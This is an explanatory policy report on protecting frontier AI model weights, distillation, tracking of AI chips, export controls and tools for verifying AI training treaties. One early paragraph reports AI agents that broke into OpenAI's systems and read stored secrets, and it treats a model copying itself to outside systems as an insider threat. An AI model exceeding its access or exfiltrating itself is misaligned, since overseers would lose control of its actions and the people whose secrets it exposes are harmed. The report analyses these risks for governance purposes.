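Anthropic's earlier policy presented SL4 as a commitment for more capable models, though a footnote let the company lower its standards if competitors did not keep up. In February 2026, it made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry instead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company did not lower its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3 on its own scale. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective protections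 at comparable cost. Anthropic says that by April it had started two "moonshot" research projects as part of an effort to find new ways to resist the best-resourced attackers.

Several breaches have become public, though they differ in what the intruders got. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026). Such access is serious, but a company can cut it off, which it can't do once someone has the weights.

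The intruder may also be an AI model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same defences apply, but their first draft has no measures specifically for such models.

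None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a foreign state. That is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader definition of "critical safety incident" than California's, which would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone had yet been harmed.

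### Standards, time and money

Government standards for AI data centres are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July 2026, covers the computing systems. It leaves buildings, staff and supply chains, where SL5 would require some of the largest changes, to a separate effort. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month listed talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026), so officials at least have more complete proposals to work from.

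Other bodies are working on parts of the same problem. The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier data centres as a distinct class of target because they hold so much value in one place and their likely attackers include states and skilled insiders.

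RAND estimated in 2024 that the most advanced measures might take about five years, which points to 2029. The SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to prepare the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to operate at SL5 now. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection could still arrive before it does.

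A major drawback of tighter security is that it would slow research, because researchers would have to wait for approvals, work without the internet and give up convenient tools. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and tighter security slows its research by 20%. After a year, it would have lost 2.4 months of that lead if its rivals kept their pace. A company might well accept that loss to protect a model that could automate research, but not to protect a year-old chatbot.

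### Distillation

Even perfect protection for the weights would not stop distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's weights never leave the original company's servers. The resulting model is not a copy of the original, and the developer still needs its own compute and a reasonably good model to start from.

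In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) describes billions of tokens, or word fragments, extracted through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used resellers to hide their locations. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, and Just Security traces reports of suspicious data collection from OpenAI back to 2024.

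The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. That claim is harder to establish than the volume of requests, because the volume doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without the extra data. Some of the advisory's details also look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

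Preventing distillation requires different measures from physical security and staff vetting. The agencies want American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. Degrading answers could hurt honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects. A company can also stop outsiders from distilling a model by never offering it to them. This fits the SL5 draft, which assumes that the most valuable models will increasingly do research inside the company instead of serving customers. However, it would also hide those models from the public.

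### What is a few months' protection worth?

Guarding a model's weights may seem pointless if anyone can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later. DeepSeek's own report estimates that its V4 model is about three to six months behind the best models, according to Lawfare. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's use of open-weight models is helping to close the gap with the United States. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China have open weights, so no security measure applies to them.

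The objection is strong for misuse by criminals. Once an open-weight model can help with a kind of attack, protecting a closed model with the same ability does almost nothing to prevent it. Until then, security gives defenders a few months to fix software or prepare for the danger. That time can be valuable, but it has to be worth the cost of the security in each case.

This argument is weaker for plans that rely on a lead, because many of them hope for a lead of only a few months. Comparisons with released models may also understate the gap, since companies use their best models internally first. If AI speeds up research, models developed six months apart will differ much more than they do today. And if Chinese developers are only months behind partly because of distillation, a powerful model that nobody outside the company can query might stay ahead for longer.

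### Secrecy and concentrated power

Security measures such as a separate network with strict vetting can also keep out most outside researchers, who need access to models to find flaws in them. Companies can also cite security as a reason to withhold information. Anthropic reasonably removes details of its protections from the public version of its safety plans, but Williams and Freund note that the company largely decides for itself what to redact. An independent reviewer has to check the redactions only if they are significant and the model is extremely capable.

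But a company can protect its weights without hiding everything else. It can announce that a model exists, report the model's capabilities, and give vetted testers access inside the secure site without letting them copy anything. The conflict grows when protection extends to research ideas, as it does in the SL5 draft, because outsiders need some of that information to judge how fast AI is advancing.

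The greater danger is that security leaves a very powerful model under the control of a few people. Marsh worried that a company safe from foreign spies could make a large advance in secret. Limiting access makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice misuse, refuse to take part or alert the authorities. Defences against outsiders also don't stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to serve them personally.

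Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate research, AI companies restrict and monitor even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive. The two-person rule in the SL5 draft also helps, if the second person is truly independent. But if intelligence agencies vet the staff and supply the defences, they may gain influence over the model, so legislators or a civilian body would need their own way to see what happens inside the company.

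A secure lead might also encourage racing. Winning is worth more if the winner's models can't be stolen, and a rival that can't steal a model may put more effort into building one. On the other hand, a leader who expects its models to be stolen gains little from slowing down. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the leader would use a secure lead for safety work or to get further ahead. Better security is therefore less clearly valuable in a contest between two states than against criminals, since hardly anyone wants criminals to have the most dangerous models.

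### Who bears the cost

A company that voluntarily slows down to protect its models may fall behind competitors that don't. The developer with the weakest security may then reach the frontier first, and a state can steal from that developer instead. This was Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to reach SL4 unilaterally. Williams and Freund accept the reasoning but fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

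The Institute for Progress (2025) calls this a market failure and proposes a deal in which the federal government would speed up permits and help with financing for very large data centres, and companies would commit to defences strong enough to resist attacks by states. The government would also help companies screen staff and test their defences, and would build a pilot data centre with very high security. The deal would give companies that want to build quickly in the United States a commercial reason to invest in security. It wouldn't apply to developers abroad, and it would speed up construction, which people who want AI to slow down would see as a drawback.

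### Conflict with deterrence

The deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes depends on rivals being able to see what a project is doing and, if necessary, sabotage it. But the SL5 draft aims to keep systems secret, unaltered and running, so a data centre that met it would be much harder to spy on or disable. A rival that expected to lose both abilities might attack before the defences were finished.

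Whether securing weights conflicts with rival states' ability to spy on and sabotage AI projects depends on the security level. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for secure weights mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and RAND includes well-resourced terrorist groups among the attackers that SL3 should stop. The strategy would fit fairly well with every major developer reaching SL3 and none reaching SL5, since the most capable states could still get in. But a state that can get in to spy or sabotage can probably also steal the weights. Governments that want both secure weights and mutual reassurance would have to agree to let rivals check on their projects, rather than rely on espionage.

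## Knowing where AI chips are and who uses them

To check on an AI project at home or abroad, a government first has to find it, and the chips are the easiest part to find. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that states could verify limits on AI training because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly paid at least $4.6 billion for 136,000 Nvidia chips, or about $34,000 each including their servers. The theft of a chip is also easier to notice than the theft of model weights, which can be copied while the originals stay in place.

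Chips get harder to count once they leave the factory. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, and most of this happens outside the United States, where American police can't easily intervene.

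### Locating, identifying and denying

A government might use chip policy to learn where chips are, to learn who rents them, or to keep them from someone, though people often discuss chip policy as if it had one aim.

A government that knows where AI chips are can tell who could train a frontier model and how many such projects the world's chips could support. Three of the six published plans depend on this knowledge.

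Knowing who rents chips matters because a developer can train a model in a data centre it doesn't own. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location doesn't show whether it is serving an American cloud company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Rules for developers, such as licensing or incident reporting, are easier to enforce if cloud companies know who is using large amounts of compute.

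Denial means trying to keep chips from a particular country or group. The case for it is that a hostile or reckless developer can do less with less compute. Unlike the other two aims, denial requires judging who is dangerous, and it gives those judged dangerous a strong reason to evade the restrictions.

Registering chips is a separate policy from restricting who can buy them. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, but Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that officials had "no reliable way" to know where chips went after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

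### Registries and customer checks

To build a chip registry, a government would require makers to record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory, buyers to report where they install it, and later owners to report any sale or move. Officials could check these entries against customs records and inspect a sample of sites.

A registry that started today would miss the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues would use supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers to find them. Owners can also lie. In 2025 the Institute for Progress warned about an American exemption that let a firm in most countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. A smuggler with 60 shell companies could have used it to import about 100,000 chips. A registry therefore has to record who controls each owner, as well as the owner's name.

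Customer checks work like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A cloud company establishes who a customer is, traces the customer's ownership to the ultimate parent company, and adds up the compute the customer rents across all sites. If the total passes a threshold, the cloud company reports the customer or applies for a licence. It has to repeat the checks because owners and uses change.

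Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to know who controls and uses AI chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was based in China. Megaspeed was registered in Singapore, but Alibaba had reportedly lent it money against its Malaysian business, and reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. A cloud company or chip seller that checked only the registered address would have noticed nothing wrong.

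### Measuring distance by delay

Regulators can test a registry entry by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced, and notes the time taken.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 ms of the server's request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is 150 times the round-trip delay in milliseconds.

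Suppose the server is in Singapore. A circle around it with a radius of 1,500 km includes all of peninsular Malaysia but doesn't reach mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 ms to reply. Its owner can't fake a faster reply, because extra equipment can only add delay. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore considers the method harder to fool than GPS, though less precise.

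A slow reply is harder to interpret because signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route. Even a chip that really is 1,200 km away would miss the 10 ms deadline, so regulators need servers fairly close to where chips are supposed to be.

The method assumes that nobody can extract the secret key, since a smuggler who did could put the key in a cheap computer near the server and ship the chip elsewhere. It also assumes that the server's position and clock are right, and that the chip is switched on and connected. New chips often don't meet that last condition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that servers may sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Neither a boxed chip nor a smuggled chip kept offline will reply, so someone still has to check in person.

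CSET assessed five kinds of location check, including video inspections and sending chips in by post. It found that only physical inspections and delay checks were good enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. CSET still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious results.

Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article, citing CSET, puts the accuracy of the checks at about 20 miles at best. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 ms, so even small network delays can affect the result. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres.

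### Smuggling and uncounted compute

For years Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and blamed the smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to follow. He also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments, after which Nvidia stopped selling to it (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

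The evidence against Megaspeed is incomplete. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Huang told the senators he had seen no proof of it. If the chips had been in a registry with delay checks, officials could have quickly learned which ones were running in Southeast Asia and sent inspectors to look for the rest.

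Trade statistics point to large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace other likely routes, including purchases by universities.

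CSET cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. All these figures are uncertain because researchers have to infer the amount of undetected smuggling from known cases.

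### The November rule and the pending bills

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly covered shipping chips to Chinese companies, not renting chips to them abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers both. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for chips going to any overseas data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

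The bureau also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the rule on remote use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its work across them. But the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the eventual use, and Megaspeed's ownership was unclear even to people who investigated it.

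The rule controls the movement of chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would also let the bureau regulate remote access to chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with location. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have some means of detecting diversion within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department would choose from about four options, one of which is delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that another option, "periodic" audits, need not be a surprise, so an owner could move chips in or out beforehand.

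The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's plans for its own location checks make his account plausible. In early December Congress was considering several chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence package, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

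### Do export controls make the world safer?

The safety argument for denying chips to China holds only if the controls gain time, someone uses that time well, and the controls don't create a self-sufficient or more hostile rival whose harm outweighs the benefit.

**Chip controls delay China's AI development.** DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips. Chinese companies also go to great trouble to get American chips, which suggests that domestic chips are not good enough or not plentiful enough. If Grunewald's estimate is right, closing both the smuggling and the rental routes would take away almost half of China's AI compute. That would set China back about a year, since its compute doubles every year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models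 and their competitors at up to nine months.

But China has repeatedly found ways round the controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the first rules underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre Chinese-made processor, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to impose. So the controls probably delay China by months, and would delay it longer if the government enforced them better. The Institute for Progress notes that one smuggled shipment was worth almost twice the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls.

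The premise that **the time is used well** has the least support. Supporters hope for slowdowns like OpenAI's over Astra, but that one lasted weeks, and no law requires a company to spend its lead on safety. Politicians who favour controls also disagree about what the lead is for. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chair, Tim Scott, describing a race that America must win. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI as well as keep chips from China's armed forces. Both can vote for the same bill, but only Warren's aim would use the time to slow AI development.

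**They don't provoke a worse rival.** The Institute for Progress, which supports export controls, warns that blanket bans create demand for foreign chips and encourage manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts. China has put great effort into its own chip industry since 2022, but it might have done so without the controls, and relaxing them hasn't reversed that effort. The United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that these sales helped Chinese developers in the short term but apparently didn't change China's drive for self-sufficiency. Reuters reported that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (cited in Crawford 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*).

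This evidence supports keeping the controls more than it supports having introduced them, because lifting them now would probably not undo any boost they gave China's chip industry. But each new restriction can still make China less willing to negotiate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a middle path between dealmaking and strict enforcement as the most likely American policy. That could be worse for safety than either, since half-enforced controls may cause most of the resentment that strict ones would while gaining little of the time.

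### Is knowing more robust than denying?

The usefulness of knowing where chips are doesn't depend on any of those three premises. It helps if the United States and China make a deal, if they race, or if the main danger turns out to be a company at home. It also keeps open the option of denying access to chips later, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count against it. A registry could also give a hostile government or a thief a list of targets for sabotage or theft, and foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American server. The Institute for Progress wants any location-reporting feature to protect privacy and contain no "kill switch", which would reduce that distrust but not remove it.

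Knowing who rents chips falls somewhere in between. It is more intrusive, because a list of large customers reveals business plans and could help a government pressure companies it dislikes. A high threshold for inclusion keeps most customers off the list, and requiring officials to justify each search would also help limit misuse.

Denying China chips can also make them harder to track, since smugglers have far more reason to hide chips than legal owners do. The more China relies on its own chips, the more of the world's compute falls outside any registry the US could run alone. A government that cares most about knowing where compute is might therefore allow more exports if the chips support location checks. The Institute for Progress proposes something similar, with looser export limits for chips that have such features. This would be a bad policy for anyone who thinks the chips themselves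 are the danger, since a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing.

Both approaches become less effective over time because, as Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms and data steadily raise what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take 625 in four years. That is fewer than the roughly 760 that a Chinese company can rent at one data centre without triggering the November rule.

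Denying a country a capability fails sooner than a registry does, because the country only needs to smuggle or make enough chips for that capability, and China already has far more than 10,000. Export controls can still limit how many copies of a model China runs and delay it in reaching the newest capabilities. A registry would stay useful for longer, but it would have to cover ever smaller clusters to keep up. At Megaspeed's prices, 625 chips cost about $21 million, which many universities and mid-sized companies could afford. MIRI proposes banning much of the research that makes AI cheaper to train, but far fewer people would accept that than a chip registry.

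## Tools for verifying agreements on AI

Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. If two countries agreed to limit AI training, for example, each would want to know whether the other's chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Knowing the address of every chip would not be enough to tell.

A verification system has to catch violations without revealing anything else, and these two demands conflict. The most thorough check on a data centre would be to give the other side a copy of everything its computers do, but the copy would include model weights, customers' messages and perhaps military work. A country that feared exposing these would refuse to sign. Self-reporting would protect every secret but wouldn't catch a country that lied. Designers therefore look for evidence that answers a specific question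 about compliance and reveals little else.

### What a treaty would need checked

A limit on AI training involves at least four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Example | Main ways to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How much training took place | No training run passed the agreed limit | Re-running samples of the work, power monitoring |
| Which chips did it | All the work ran on these 20,000 registered chips | Registries, location checks, inspections |
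| What the work was for | This site only served customers | Network records, power monitoring, interviews with staff |
| No hidden site exists | The country has declared every large data centre | Satellites, electricity records, intelligence, whistleblowers |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and how much of it is used for training among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying agreements and finds that the proposals focus more on policing known data centres than on finding unknown ones. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they can monitor only the chips that a state chooses to show them.

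No single tool covers all four claims, so most proposals combine several, and a cheat would have to get past all of them. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre, plus a separate facility, checked by both sides, that can test confidential data without exposing it. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices.

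### Inspections and re-runs

Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors on site. Inspectors can find undeclared racks, swapped chips and extra cables, but they can't see what a chip is computing, and an operator can remove evidence before a scheduled visit. Inspection is the closest method to ready because it depends more on trained people than on new technology. If inspectors can't establish what a site is doing, the parties can, as a crude fallback, cut its power and check that it stays off.

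The other side can check the computing itself if the operator declares every job and keeps the code and data. It picks a few jobs at random and repeats parts of them on computers it trusts. If the results differ, the declaration may have been false. If checkers re-run one job in a thousand, they have about a 10% chance of catching an operator who mislabels 100 jobs and a 99% chance of catching one who mislabels 5,000. A large training run takes many thousands of steps, so even sparse sampling would probably expose a mislabeled one.

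Re-runs can't catch work that the operator never declared. They can also produce mismatches when the operator has done nothing wrong, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and small rounding differences build up. The mathematics is more developed than the engineering. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a review by the engineering firm Amodo, which rated the security of the re-run computers, the reporting of results and the physical audits as "not on track". Nobody had begun testing a re-run system by attacking it.

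### Recording network traffic

Network taps could catch undeclared work too, because a data centre has to send its results somewhere. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, describes a design that tries to meet both demands:

1. A splitter copies the light in the data centre's cables to a small recording device.
2. The device turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but can't be turned back into it.
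3. The other side receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the other side names some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computer room at the site.
5. Computers there confirm the match, re-run the work, and release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on a cheating state wanting to stay in the treaty. Such a state has to avoid detection every time, whereas an open attacker can try again after each failure. An operator might still find a route around the taps, or blame a mismatch on a faulty cable. Inspectors who accept such excuses make cheating safer, but the treaty won't last long if they treat every fault as cheating. The draft therefore calls for an agreed procedure for investigating faults and a limit on how many each side may have.

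Engineers haven't yet shown that the taps work at scale. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether the light will still be strong enough after splitting and whether factories could make enough devices in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a data centre that only runs finished models. This is easier because running a finished model usually doesn't require the constant, heavy traffic between chips that training across many chips does.

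### Listening to the power supply

Power use is easier to measure without the operator's help. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again, roughly once a second. The site's electricity use rises and falls in the same rhythm.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to record the current it drew while running 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of these recordings, software could distinguish between training a model, running one, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98% using readings from the chips themselves, but detection fell to 43%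 for one kind of disguised training. A chip's operator can also falsify these readings more easily than those from an outside probe.

Both teams taught their software to recognize AI training from examples, so an operator might evade it with a disguise it had never seen. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the permitted work on one chip and had the monitor flag anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

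That false-alarm rate would still be a problem at scale. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be higher, because the tested chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and answered requests for less than 30 minutes.

The monitor also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the recording session and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and it did not test disguises designed to beat this monitor.

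A meter on the whole building's power supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that it could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise the paper found was to vary the amount of work in each step. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

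All the power methods depend on training looking different from running a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may not last, because developers increasingly improve models' performance by having them compute for longer when they answer. A treaty that only counted training would miss a growing part of what makes AI capable.

### Devices attached to chips

A device on or beside the chip could record the chip's operations directly, limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or stop it from running without a valid licence. This would give the most detailed evidence with the fewest inspectors, but each state would have to trust electronics that the other could have tampered with. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The LessWrong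 draft adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. It recommends that each side use its own devices and compare the results.

Lucid plans a more realistic test, on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded European research institute. Small devices will record where the servers are, which model they have loaded and how much power they draw. The institute will try to defeat the devices with attacks that Lucid can't review beforehand, and will publish the results even if they are bad. The project runs for 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid, which sells this kind of technology, says that the system isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

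### Finding hidden sites

Finding a secret data centre is mostly work for intelligence agencies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups satellites with the methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts, and satellites can pick out its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

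Sales records help narrow the search. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million might remain untraced. Staff interviews and rewards for whistleblowers can reveal a site that satellites miss, though small sites employ few people and a state can threaten those who talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Their estimates use only public methods, and intelligence agencies may do better.

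### The MIRI draft: count the computation

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips at first, but the researchers hope tamper-resistant chips would later reduce the need for inspections. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the agreement's research ban.

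Whether the gaps in satellite coverage matter depends on the limit. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach the MIRI limit and the 10²⁷ limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The estimates are based on each H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
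| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

A lower training limit makes an agreement safer if everyone complies, but harder to verify. Under the MIRI limit, a site too small for satellites to recognise could break the treaty in a month. Under the higher limit, the same site would be harmless for decades if AI methods didn't improve. But the higher limit would also let everyone openly train much more capable models, and Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

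### Plan A: open the research

*AI 2040: Plan A* begins with a similar search for chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of them and move them to sites that both countries audit. Training would stop at first, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that monitors would check that the chips run only existing models. Training would then resume under "total research transparency", which means everyone in the world could see anything a researcher at an AI company could see, such as training code or test results. Weights and customers' conversations would stay private.

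If AI companies had no research secrets, inspectors would have none to leak, which would remove much of the conflict between checking and secrecy. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says she thinks this openness would radically simplify both deciding on the rules and enforcing them. Thousands of outside experts, including competitors' staff, could examine the research themselves.

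Cotra had just helped produce a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss them. When they could talk to other experts, many new considerations came up.

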